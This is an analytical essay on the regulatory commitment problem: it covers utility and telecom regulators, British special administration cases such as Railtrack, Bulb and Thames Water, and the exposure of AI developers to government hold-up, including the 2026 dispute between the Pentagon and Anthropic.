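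This example assumes that the regulator knows the company's costs. Levine, Rickman and Trillas (2006), in *Price Regulation and the Commitment Problem*, drop that assumption. As in Levine and Rickman's model, their regulator sees only the total cost. In one of their simulations, an efficient company invests the right amount once α is about 1.3, but an inefficient one does so only when α is above about 1.45. When investment reduces costs by more, a wider range of regulators do better than a neutral one. When there is nothing to invest in, a regulator who is even slightly too friendly does harm.

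### How friendliness turns into capture

Levine, Rickman and Trillas describe capture, in which a company gains influence over its regulator. In their model, the company offers the regulator a share of its profits, for example through a future job, which raises the regulator's α. They find that a limited amount of capture can raise welfare, and note that a government could get the same result by appointing a friendly regulator and keeping lobbyists away.

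The two routes differ in who chooses α. A government can try to choose a regulator who suits customers. A lobbying company will spend whatever brings it the most profit and has no reason to stop when customers start to lose. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on finding the right degree of capture, and that they have not explained how to find it.

Evidence supports both sides of this trade-off. Evans and colleagues cite a comparison of American states by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who found lower electricity prices where voters elect the regulator and more investment where politicians appoint one. They also cite Tomaso Duso's study of American mobile telephony, which found that companies used lobbying to avoid price regulation in the markets where it would have reduced prices most.

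A government choosing a regulator can look at candidates' track records. When Tom Winsor became Britain's rail regulator in 1999, the press described him as a hawkish lawyer who would make life harder for train companies. Spain's first electricity regulator had run the competition authority, and the second had sat on the board of Endesa, the main electricity company. But a candidate's record is only a rough guide to what they will do in office, so Levine and Rickman suggest a legal ceiling on prices as a safeguard. In the example above, a ceiling of £14.42 would ensure that even a regulator with an α of 3 left customers no worse off than without the investment. Setting the ceiling correctly requires much of the cost information that the regulator lacks.

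### Why governments created these agencies

Western Europe had only a few independent regulatory agencies in the early 1980s, but by 2000 they were common. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, examined 17 countries and seven fields, from telecommunications to food safety, between about 1950 and 2002. The analysis covers 77 new agencies and estimates how likely a country without an agency in some field was to create one in a given year:

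| Change in circumstances | Chance of a new agency before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities are privatised | 4% | 14% |
| Utility markets open to competition, in a country where laws are easy to change | 0% | 10% |
| Government has to carry out a 1997 EU telecom directive | 3% | 42% |
| Share of possible agencies in similar fields that already exist rises from 10% to 90% | 3% | 33% |

The percentages are comparable only within a row, because Gilardi held different things constant in each. The first two rows support the idea that governments use agencies to reassure investors. Opening markets made no difference where many politicians could block a change in the law, presumably because investors there already had some protection. If so, independent agencies are most needed where power is concentrated. But Spiller and Tommasi point out that such agencies need divided powers, so their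 independence is least secure there.

The directive required governments that still owned a telephone company to separate ownership from regulation, to stop them from favouring their own companies. Such favouritism is a different problem from taking private investors' quasi-rents. In 1999 eight of the EU's 15 members held a majority of their main telephone company's shares.

Gilardi attributes the last row to imitation, with governments creating agencies because having one had become normal. This is plausible, but the measure is the share of agencies that already existed, so any other pressure that grew over the same years would produce a similar pattern. The data also record only whether an agency existed, not whether ministers respected its decisions. An investor can infer little from an agency's existence if the government created it to comply with a directive or to follow a fashion.

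### Telephone lines in Africa and Latin America

*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets* (Wallsten 1999) is the best-known early test of whether regulators help investment. It covers 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997 and compares each with itself over time, controlling for income, population and other influences. It counts a country as having a separate regulator if the agency was not directly under a ministry.

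Countries that privatised without a separate regulator had about 1.45 fewer telephone lines per 100 people than Wallsten's model otherwise predicts, a large shortfall given the sample average of 4.45. With a separate regulator, the shortfall was only about 0.2. The difference was greater for payphones, with nearly 220 fewer per million people without a separate regulator and almost 650 more with one. Competition was more consistently associated with better service. Each mobile operator not owned by the old telephone company was associated with about 0.25 more lines per 100 people and with cheaper local calls.

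Wallsten acknowledges that a yes-or-no measure of whether a country has a regulator treats a well-staffed agency the same as one with no staff, and thinks the measure is better read as a sign that the country was reforming its regulation in general. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since bad service may lead a government to privatise its telephone company. Countries that passed telecom reform laws had fewer lines, and Wallsten thinks poor service probably led to the laws.

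Gutierrez, in *An Index of Telecommunication Regulatory Frameworks*, replaces the yes-or-no measure with a score. The average score for 24 Latin American and Caribbean countries rose from 0.33 in 1986–90 to 0.47 in 1991–95 and 0.74 in 1996–97. Main lines per 100 people rose from 7.1 to 9.7 and then 12.3 over the same periods. The parallel rise is weak evidence of a connection, since incomes, democracy and the region's credit ratings were also improving.

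Gutierrez also compares growth before and after privatisation. In 11 countries that privatised, average annual growth rose from 5.7% to 13.5%. In 12 that had not yet privatised, it rose from 5.1% in the 1980s to 8.7% in the 1990s. Much of the gap comes from Bolivia, Guyana and Peru, where growth exceeded 23% a year. Median growth rose from 5.1% to 9.5% in the countries that privatised and from 5.1% to about 8.2% in those that had not, so most of the improvement also occurred without privatisation.

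### Whether investment brings independence

These comparisons would mislead if countries that were going to invest more anyway also chose independent regulators. In Gilardi's results, governments tended to create agencies when they privatised utilities or opened markets. Those reforms can raise investment by themselves, so a comparison of countries with and without an agency may measure the combined effect of the agency and the reforms.

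A simple comparison could also be biased against independent regulators. In the model by Evans and colleagues, a country gains most from delegating to an independent regulator when it badly needs new infrastructure, while one that already has good networks can manage without it. If governments behave accordingly, independent regulators will be more common in countries with poor networks and will look less useful than they are.

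Agencies that governments created under EU pressure might offer a fairer test, because those governments did not choose the timing. But European telecom markets opened fully to competition in 1998, at almost the same time. Evans and colleagues mention Jordi Gual and Francesc Trillas's index of regulatory independence, which covers a single year and gives no robust result on the effects of independence. The evidence as a whole is compatible with independence having a useful effect, but nobody has cleanly separated that effect from those of the accompanying reforms.

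### Sharing a network after it succeeds

Even an independent regulator can hold up a telephone company without cutting prices to households. It can require the company to lease its network to rivals, which is known as access regulation. The United States introduced this requirement for local telephone networks in 1996, and in 2000 the EU required its members' established telephone companies to lease out their local lines. Customers benefit from the competition, but the rule can discourage a company from building new infrastructure.

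Suppose a fibre network costs £1,000m to build and will be worth £1,600m if customers want it and £400m if they do not. With even chances, the average value is £1,000m, so the company is just willing to build. If the network succeeds, the regulator then orders the owner to lease it to rivals at prices based on its cost, which reduces its value to £1,000m. If it fails, rivals have little interest in leasing it and nobody makes up the owner's loss. A company that expects this faces an average value of £700m, so it should not build. The regulator may still think the price is fair because it covers the full cost of the successful network, forgetting that the network might have failed.

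Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, looked for this pattern among more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They measured each company's network by the value of its land, buildings and equipment, and they measured access regulation with an index of five legal measures that help rivals use the established company's lines. They estimated three relationships together because regulation may affect investment by the established company and its rivals, and investment may affect regulation.

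They found that regulators opened networks further after the established company had invested more, but did not react to investment by its rivals. They call this a commitment problem. They estimate that doubling an established company's network would raise the index, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.86 in their data, by about 0.11 in the short run. They also cite Robert Crandall's similar finding for the United States that leasing charges in 2002 tended to be lower where established companies had spent more in the late 1990s.

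Grajek and Röller estimate that a typical tightening of access rules eventually reduced the established company's network by 47% and increased its rivals' combined networks by 96%. Individual rivals seem to have invested less, so the increase came from growth in their number. This fits poorly with the "ladder of investment" theory, which holds that rivals who start by leasing lines will later build their own. They estimate that the EU lost €16.4 billion of investment in total.

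That total is probably much too high. The estimates are in logarithms, and Grajek and Röller read them directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. An exact conversion gives a fall of about 37% for the established companies and a rise of about 162% for their rivals. Applied to the same average networks, these figures give a loss of roughly €3 billion. On this reading, access regulation mostly moved investment from established companies to newcomers.

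The finding about regulators' behaviour also has weaknesses. To separate cause from effect, Grajek and Röller needed something that predicted the size of established companies' networks but was not influenced by regulation, and what they used was only a weak predictor. Deutsche Telekom, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, paid for the research and helped collect the data. A regulator may also have opened a growing network because its owner was becoming too powerful, rather than because the investment was already sunk. And since Grajek and Röller did not study prices, we cannot tell from their results whether customers lost more from lower investment than they gained from competition.

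### Germany's regulatory holiday

A government can try to solve the hold-up problem by promising not to regulate new networks for a time, which the industry calls a regulatory holiday. In the mid-2000s Deutsche Telekom was planning a fast broadband network that would cost about €3 billion, and wanted an assurance that it would not have to share the network. In 2007 the German parliament changed the telecommunications law so that new markets would in principle be free of regulation. The regulator could step in only if competition would otherwise suffer in the long run.

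The European Commission sued, and in December 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law breached EU rules because the German parliament had restricted the national regulator's power to decide which markets needed regulation. This reasoning creates a difficulty for commitment by delegation, because the independence that protects a regulator from pressure to exploit investors also prevents parliament from promising investors what the regulator will do.

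There were good reasons to distrust this promise. The German state still owned a large stake in Deutsche Telekom, so it stood to gain from protecting the company against competitors. A holiday is also economically flawed because it ends once the network is built and the investment is sunk. If the fibre network in the example needs 15 years to repay its cost, a five-year holiday leaves the owner exposed to regulation for the other ten.

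### Ofcom's fair bet

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, makes the promise itself through its "fair bet" principle, which holds that when investors decide to build, they should expect to earn their cost of capital on average. Since some networks will fail, the owner of a successful one must be able to earn more than that. In the example, the regulator would have to let the owner of the successful network keep its full value of £1,600m.

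In 2021 Ofcom applied this principle to Openreach, the part of BT that runs its network. It capped the price of a basic broadband service but left Openreach free to set prices for its fastest fibre services, and said it did not expect to impose cost-based prices on fibre until at least 2031. In March 2025 it proposed to keep broadly the same approach in its 2026 review, which covers the five years to March 2031. A ten-year horizon should be worth more to investors than the usual five, since in Bouvard and Jullien's model a regulator's commitment is stronger the longer the regulator waits between price changes.

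The promise matters most, and is hardest to keep, after a network has succeeded. The regulator then has to judge how likely success was at the start, and people tend to see whatever happened as inevitable. If Ofcom later decided that the chance of success had been 80% instead of 50%, it would calculate that a successful network needed to be worth only £1,150m for the bet to be fair. The owner would lose £450m even though Ofcom had kept to its principle. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing its estimate of the odds before the company builds.

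Several newer companies have borrowed heavily to build fibre networks. As long as Ofcom wants them to survive, they also protect Openreach in the way Mercury once protected BT.

### How long independence lasts

Gilardi warned in 2005 that saying independent agencies were here to stay would be "a bold claim". Mexico is the clearest recent case of a country abolishing them. A constitutional reform in 2013 created an autonomous telecommunications institute, mainly to control América Móvil, which dominated the market. But the institute's independence also protected América Móvil in 2017, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not forbid the company to charge rivals for connecting calls to its network, because setting such charges was the institute's job.

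This protection depended on the constitution, and in December 2024 the governing coalition used its large majority to amend it. The amendment abolished the telecommunications institute, the competition authority and the energy regulators. The government argued that the agencies were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries. A new telecommunications commission took over in 2025 as part of a digital agency that answers to the president. Putting a regulator in the constitution makes it harder to abolish, but gives it little protection from a government with a very large majority.

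In the United States, President Trump challenged the independence of regulators without any change in the law. The law allowed a president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld this limit in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these faults. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. It heard *Trump v. Slaughter* that December.

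Supporters of the president's position argue that voters cannot hold anyone responsible for officials whom the president cannot remove. Investors had reason to worry well before any final judgment, because Slaughter was out of office while the courts considered whether the president could dismiss her. A regulator who can lose the job at once and regain it only after a year or more of litigation would struggle to resist a president. The case concerns the federal president's powers, so it does not directly affect the state commissions that set most household electricity prices. Their independence depends on each state's law and politics.

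## When the state may take control of a utility: British special administration

Governments that held down a utility's prices usually left its owners in charge. British law also lets ministers ask a court to remove an essential utility from its owners' control through special administration. The court appoints an administrator, who must keep the service running while looking for a new owner or a way to rescue the company. This is a conditional takeover regime because the state may use the power only under stated conditions, known as the trigger.

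Investors fear that ministers will use the power before the conditions for it are met. In 2001, shareholders in the rail company Railtrack accused ministers of creating those conditions themselves. Thames Water's critics now accuse ministers of failing to use the power when they have every reason to.

### The trigger in three industries

*Special administration orders made on special petitions* (2024), which is section 24 of the Water Industry Act 1991, sets out the grounds for water companies. The energy and rail laws are narrower:

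| Law | Main trigger | Administrator's task |
|---|---|---|
| Water Industry Act 1991 | Actual or likely insolvency, or a serious breach of the company's main duties or of an enforcement order | Keep water and sewerage services running until a transfer or rescue |
| Railways Act 1993 | Actual or likely insolvency | Keep the railway running until a transfer to another company |
| Energy Act 2011, for gas and electricity suppliers | Actual or likely insolvency | Keep supplies going at the lowest reasonable cost until a rescue or transfer |

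All three laws also cover the rare case in which ministers want to wind up a company in the public interest.

The minister can apply to the court without the regulator's agreement, but the regulator, though independent, can apply only with the minister's consent. The court must be satisfied that a ground exists, and even then it "may" make the order, so it can refuse.

Lenders have less control over a water company than over an ordinary company. PwC's *Water Industry Special Administration Process* explains that lenders cannot appoint their own administrator out of court. If someone petitions to wind up a water company and the court would otherwise grant the petition, it must order special administration instead.

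The ground of serious breach in the water law concerns a company's "principal duty" to maintain its supply and sewerage systems. Breaking another licence condition, such as the one requiring a sound credit rating, is not enough. A breach of the principal duty also doesn't count if the regulator, Ofwat, has formally decided not to enforce the duty, which it may do when the company promises to put things right.

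### What shareholders and lenders receive

The administrator is an insolvency specialist who answers to the court. The state does not become the owner. Shareholders keep their shares but lose control, and receive only what is left after the creditors have been paid. If a company owes £16bn to lenders of equal rank and the administrator sells the business for £12bn, the lenders get 75p in the pound and the shareholders get nothing.

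Under rules that took effect in early 2024, lenders to water companies may recover less in a special administration than in an ordinary one. In an ordinary administration, a lender whose loan is secured on an asset is entitled to its market value when the administrator sells it. Clifford Chance's *water industry companies special administration regime* (2024) says that the new rules base the payment on the best price consistent with the purpose of the special administration. If an asset would fetch £100m on the open market but the best price consistent with keeping the water running is £80m, the lender may have to accept £80m.

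Ministers thus worsened the terms for lenders whose money was already sunk. But lenders had years of warning about some of the changes, which came from a 2010 Act that had not yet taken effect. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *recent changes to the special administration regime for water companies* also describes a change that could help lenders: an administrator may now try to rescue the company instead of transferring its business. PwC notes that this option is not available if the company was put into administration for failing to perform its duties.

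The government may have to lend the administrator money to keep the service going. In 2025 the UK Parliament gave ministers the power to change water companies' licence conditions to recover any loss on these loans. This makes a takeover cheaper for the Treasury by passing part of the risk to water customers.

### How Railtrack ran out of money

Railtrack owned Britain's railway tracks, signals and most stations. The government sold it to investors in 1996, and an independent rail regulator decided how much income it needed. In October 2000 the regulator, Tom Winsor, allowed it £14.7bn, in 1998–99 prices, to run, maintain and renew the network for five years, according to the Department for Transport.

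That same month a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield and killed four people. Railtrack slowed trains across the country while it looked for similar cracks, and its costs rose sharply. The government told Parliament that the company claimed to need an extra £700m a year to put the track in proper condition (Hansard, 2001). In April 2001 ministers agreed to bring forward £1.5bn of investment planned for after 2006. On 25 July Railtrack's chairman told the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, that things were far worse than he had thought in April, and that without more public money the company could not declare itself a going concern when it published its results on 8 November.

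Byers decided in August that he needed a fallback, and officials began preparing for administration. On 5 October he refused any further money. Railtrack's remaining hope was an interim review by Winsor, who could raise what train companies paid to use the tracks. According to an MP's account in Hansard, Winsor told MPs that Byers had warned him that day that the government would introduce legislation to direct him if he intervened. Public Finance's *Byers stands by his actions* (2001) reports that Byers denied making a threat but admitted that officials had drafted such legislation. The Independent reported that he blamed commercial confidentiality for his failure to discuss Railtrack's problems with the regulator earlier.

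The High Court put Railtrack into administration on Sunday 7 October. The government's evidence was that the company would be £700m short by early December and £1.7bn short by the end of March. Six days earlier, ministers had paid it £337m, the first instalment of the April deal.

On those figures Railtrack was likely to become insolvent, which met the condition for special administration. But the forecast depended on two public decisions. Byers controlled one, the subsidy, and his threat to legislate discouraged Winsor from making the other independently. A court that considers only whether a company is likely to run out of money will not find out whether the regulator would have helped it without political pressure.

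Byers had a reasonable case too. Railtrack had asked for more money again within months of a generous deal, and taxpayers subsidised the train companies that would have paid Winsor's higher charges. Railtrack also made a rescue harder when, according to BBC News, it told Winsor that a review was pointless unless he could finish it in 24 hours.

### The Weir judgment

Railtrack's shares had once reached 1,768p and last traded at 280p before administration. Ministers at first said that taxpayers would not compensate shareholders, but in 2002 the government put up £300m towards a settlement. BBC News' *Railtrack ruling was 'inevitable'* (2005) reports that institutional investors accepted about 250p a share, 11% below the last price. Another 49,000 private shareholders wanted more and sued for £157m, an average of about £3,200 each, in the name of Geoffrey Weir, a retired Railtrack engineer.

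In *Weir and others v Secretary of State for Transport and Another* (2005), the shareholders accused Byers of "targeted malice" and of interfering with their possessions, contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. Mr Justice Lindsay rejected the claim. He found no intention to harm the shareholders and reasoned that a funder does not cause a company's insolvency by paying only what the company is entitled to.

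Suppose a rail company is entitled to £300m of subsidy and needs £400m to pay its debts. On Lindsay's reasoning, a government that pays exactly £300m has not caused the company to fail, even if it knows to the day when the failure will come. If it had paid only £250m, the company could have sued for the other £50m. The protection therefore covers only money that the state owes, even if the state has usually provided more.

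The shareholders had also chosen a claim that was very hard to prove. A minister can want a company out of private hands, and know that its owners will lose money, without intending to hurt them. Winsor called their losses a "by-product" of Byers's actions and their defeat almost inevitable. He also thought that the government had "jumped the gun", which is consistent because the court did not have to decide whether a more patient minister would have waited.

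Byers resigned after a series of rows, including one over Railtrack. At the trial three years later, he admitted that he had told MPs something untrue when he denied that discussions about Railtrack's future had begun before the July meeting. The judge described his explanation as "little above gibberish" but did not find him generally untruthful.

Investors would probably demand higher returns after such an episode, but the effect is hard to isolate. The order came less than four weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when markets were already unsettled. Railtrack's successor, the not-for-profit Network Rail, took over its debts and borrowed with government support, so its interest rates did not reflect private investors' fears. Lenders had lost little, which probably limited the damage. But even a small effect would have been expensive. An extra quarter of a percentage point on £50bn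 of privately financed utility assets costs customers £125m a year, nearly as much as the private shareholders' whole claim.

### Bulb and the price cap

Bulb supplied gas and electricity to about 1.6 million British homes when wholesale prices soared in 2021. The regulator, Ofgem, capped household prices and at that time adjusted the cap only every six months, so Bulb had to sell energy for less than it cost. Dozens of smaller suppliers failed in the same way, and Ofgem moved their customers to competitors. Bulb was too big for that, so on 24 November 2021 it became the first energy supplier to enter special administration.

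Here too, a public rule helped cause the insolvency, but nobody had a plausible motive for using the price cap to seize Bulb. The company had also bought too little energy in advance, and better-prepared suppliers survived under the same cap. Regulators' ordinary price decisions constantly affect utilities' solvency, so a law that barred takeover whenever the state had contributed to an insolvency would almost never allow a takeover.

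Bulb also shows how uncertain the cost of a takeover can be. The government had to finance the company's energy purchases during a price crisis, and in November 2022 its official forecaster expected the rescue to cost about £6.5bn. Octopus Energy took over the customers that December. The following March, after wholesale prices had fallen, the National Audit Office reported an expected loss of £246m, because Octopus was due to repay most of the money.

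### Thames Water

Thames Water serves 16 million people in and around London. In 2024 its owners cancelled a planned investment, and Ofwat put the company under closer supervision. By 30 September 2026 the company owed £19.81bn, up from £18.52bn six months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026).

Ministers have repeatedly said they are ready to act. When the investment firm KKR abandoned a rescue of Thames Water in June 2025, the government said it was "ready to intervene" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 a minister said the government "would not hesitate" to apply to the court if the company became insolvent, but preferred a "market-led solution" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July the company announced that its cash would last only until the final quarter of the year. Kleinman (2026), in *Well runs dry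 for Thames Water creditors*, reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had come to prefer special administration.

By November the government had shelved the idea. Mortimer (2026), in *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour's Water Industry Links*, reports that ministers did not think Thames had reached the legal threshold. *Our response to Defra's letter*, by We Own It, quotes the environment department calling the company "stable". We Own It, which campaigns for public ownership, finds this astonishing because the company's shareholders have written off their investment.

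The water and rail laws use the same test for insolvency, which is whether a company "is or is likely to be unable to pay its debts". Ministers applied it to Railtrack two months before the company was forecast to run short of money. In July 2026 Thames was between three and six months from running out of cash, yet ministers did not treat it as likely to fail. The difference was that Railtrack needed money from a government that had decided to refuse it, whereas Thames's lenders were willing to keep lending. They had good reason, since a takeover might have cost them more than another loan, and they charged close to 10% interest.

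The EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), from the MPs who oversee the environment department, concludes that the test for the other route, serious breach of duty, is too vague. Although Thames Water's record of leaks and sewage spills seems to favour this route, an application based on poor performance alone would risk a legal battle, so insolvency is the only credible route.

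Good Law Project's *Thames Water* (2026) argues that the state could bring about that insolvency whenever it liked. The campaign group says that Thames has been in fundamental breach of its licence for more than two years and survives only because Ofwat accepted its recovery plan in 2024. If Ofwat ended the plan, the company would become insolvent "at the stroke of a pen". Railtrack's shareholders accused Byers of doing something similar, but Good Law Project regards it as the regulator's duty. On the reasoning in *Weir*, ending a concession after the company had failed to keep its side would probably be lawful. Investors would still learn that the trigger for special administration depended on how long the regulator was willing to tolerate a breach.

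### What the threat achieved

The power has influenced Thames's lenders without anyone using it. London & Valley Water, a consortium of senior creditors, offered £3.35bn of new equity in March 2026. In June, Emma Reynolds, then environment secretary, opposed the creditors' plan as an "unfair cost to consumers", according to Morning Star's *‘Renationalisation is the only way to end Thames Water farce’*. After Burnham took office, the creditors said they would improve the plan.

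Thames's board recommended the new version to Ofwat on 1 December. *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (Wraight, 2026) sets out the terms. The creditors would write off about £7.4bn of debt and put in £3.5bn of equity. The company would pay all its outstanding fines without charging customers for them, and shareholders would normally receive no dividends before April 2035. The government would also get a golden share, which usually carries a veto over matters such as a change of control. Daily Maverick's *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) quotes the consortium as saying ministers could use it to enforce the new owners' promises.

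Fear of a takeover probably explains some of these concessions, but the equity rose by only £150m, and lenders to a company with so much debt were going to lose money anyway. Ofwat has not yet decided. Wraight (2026) reports in *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn* that the creditors have also agreed to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, subject to a court hearing on 13 January. If the court approves, insolvency, the trigger for special administration, will again look less likely.

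### Why ministers wait

Cost is the most obvious deterrent. Armstrong (2026), in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration*, put the possible bill for taxpayers at £2bn. Suppose an immediate takeover would cost the Treasury that much. If ministers wait, there is an even chance that lenders will rescue the company at no public cost; otherwise, the takeover will cost £2.4bn. Waiting therefore costs the Treasury £1.2bn on average, less than the £2bn for acting now, so it waits. But if customers meanwhile suffer £1bn of extra leaks, pollution and interest, waiting costs the country £2.2bn on average, and an immediate takeover would have been better.

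The Treasury may also recover most of its £2bn. The MPs' committee expects that a later sale of Thames could offset the early costs, and the government recovered most of the money it spent on Bulb. But the minister who approves a takeover has to find the money at once, and a successor may get the credit for the sale.

Ministers may also worry that losses in special administration would make lenders charge other water companies more. This argument is weaker now because Thames's senior lenders are offering to write off about 40% of their main class of debt without a takeover, so other lenders can already see how much they might lose.

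Taking over a water company can embarrass a government, and so can holding back. A government that takes over becomes answerable for every burst pipe and bill increase. The MPs would rather see a dispute with creditors than a deal that forgives fines. Holding back has also drawn criticism. In *Burnham must explain Thames Water U-turn*, the Liberal Democrats accuse the prime minister of abandoning his own policy, and the Greens have pointed to Labour politicians' links with water companies. Labour MPs deny that these links had any undue influence.

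In August the government considered changing insolvency law to make a takeover easier (Barber 2026, *Andy Burnham ‘right’ to look at changing insolvency laws*). The committee would accept emergency legislation for Thames if necessary, but wants it narrow enough not to set a precedent for other companies. That may be hard to achieve, because investors elsewhere would see that Parliament had rewritten the trigger for special administration when ministers found it inconvenient, much as Byers had been ready to rewrite the rail regulator's powers.

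For the longer term, the committee recommends clearer thresholds for poor performance. It also wants special administration to begin sooner when a failing company disobeys key instructions, such as an order to raise new equity. These changes would make it harder for ministers to delay a takeover while the service deteriorated. But a regulator could then trigger special administration by ordering the owners to raise more money than anyone would give them.

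## How exposed AI developers are to government hold-up

Like utilities and telecom companies, the companies that build the most capable AI models spend heavily before they earn anything, and governments can change the terms afterwards. No regulator sets prices for the American leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their customers, unlike Thames Water's, can switch to another supplier. A government that wanted to hold these companies up would be more likely to control when they release a model, dictate how customers may use it, or demand a share of the company.

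### What an AI developer cannot get back

Training a model takes a long computing run, and its cost is mostly sunk because rivals with their own models have little reason to buy an ageing one. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, collects training-cost estimates for successive OpenAI models: $4–5m for GPT-3 in 2020, $60–100m for GPT-4 in 2023 and about $500m for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say the cost of staying at the frontier grows 2 to 3.5 times a year.

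Models also lose their value quickly. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that this takes only months, because a newer model soon appears. A government therefore has much less time to hold up a model's developer than a power plant's owner, but a short delay does the developer more damage. If a $1,000m model has to earn back its cost evenly over one year, a 19-day ban costs its developer about $52m, or 5% of the total. The same interruption would take up about 0.25% of a power plant's 20-year life.

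Data centres last longer than models, and their chips can run any developer's software. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a shortage of these chips, so an owner in a dispute with the government could probably sell or lease them to someone else. But the building and its power connection cannot move, and if the government acted against the whole industry, every owner would be selling at once. Developers also rent much of their computing power. Amazon, for example, has invested $8bn in Anthropic and sold it computing services, so some of the sunk cost falls on cloud companies that have other customers. A developer may still owe rent for years, much as AEP Ohio's data-centre customers owe minimum charges.

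Staff are the easiest asset to move. A government that seized a developer would get its computers and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the researchers could resign before building the next model. Their choice of other employers is limited, though, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models. An American researcher who disliked the government's terms could join another American developer, but that developer would be subject to the same government.

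### Many rivals and a billion users

Competition removes the usual excuse for controlling a utility's prices, that it may be a monopoly. Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese companies trail the three leaders, and some of them let anyone download their weights. Moonshot released one of these free models, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Free alternatives limit what a developer can charge, and therefore the quasi-rent a government could take from it.

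But rivals also make it easier for a government to punish a single AI developer, because it can buy from another. A city that ruins its only electricity company, by contrast, may lose power. In February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

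More than a billion people use AI, so its customers are also voters, as a utility's are. But many pay nothing, and a politician would win few votes by promising cheaper chatbots. Voters worry more about jobs, safety and data centres near their homes. These worries give a government reasons to restrict AI developers even when nobody complains about prices.

### When the government needs the next model

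A government has an unusually strong reason to keep its word to AI developers because AI development needs further investment. If training costs double every year, next year's training will cost as much as all previous years combined.

Take a developer that still has to recover $1,000m spent on models. They lose 80% of their value in a year, so it must spend $800m a year to keep up. As in the earlier example of a growing network, let each $1 it invests bring users 80 cents of benefit beyond what they pay, and discount the future at 8%:

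| What happens after the government breaks its word | Government could take | Users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invests again | $1,000m | $8,000m |
| Investment resumes after two years | $1,000m | $1,141m |
| A rival supplies equally good models | $1,000m | Nothing |
| Nobody invests again, but each new model has an even chance of being the last one needed | $1,000m | $1,103m |
| The last model needed already exists, and is worth $20,000m | $20,000m | Nothing |

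The first two rows are much more reassuring than the results for that network because models depreciate much faster. The loss would also show up quickly, so even a government with an election in two years might care about it.

This protects the industry better than it protects any one company. In the third row, the government still needs new models but does not need them from the developer it has cheated. A rival's model may be a few months behind, which gives the leading developer some protection, but perhaps not much.

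The case in the last row is the most dangerous for investors. Schneier and Sanders write that the leading developers present themselves to investors as competitors in a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace people at most work. A government that believed this might expect one system to give it a lasting military advantage, or to design its own successors. It would then no longer need private investors, and it would gain far more than the cost of training by taking the system. As with the last power plant, investors who foresaw this would hesitate to fund even the earlier models. They might still invest if each model paid for itself within months, because they could recover their money before the decisive one arrived.

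National security also makes it harder to penalise a government that breaks its word. Courts are reluctant to overrule military judgements, and officials can keep their reasons secret, so investors may be unable to tell whether a restriction on a model is justified or opportunistic. American policy in 2026 tested these protections.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic built special versions for them, and its contract terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during discussions about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

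The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a status meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

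The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might interfere with its operations, and Hegseth said that soldiers would never be "held hostage" by technology companies. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two restrictions. If so, the military had its own reason to fear hold-up, since a supplier could refuse when the military had no time to find another.

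Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin found that officials had wanted to punish the company for criticising them in public. The officials' own conduct also counted against them, because Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security just before calling Anthropic a threat, and Michael had emailed the company on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

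The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which a different court reviews. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A developer could do this without a back door into installed models, by building its preferences into the next version. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed how unpredictable such models are. The third, Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

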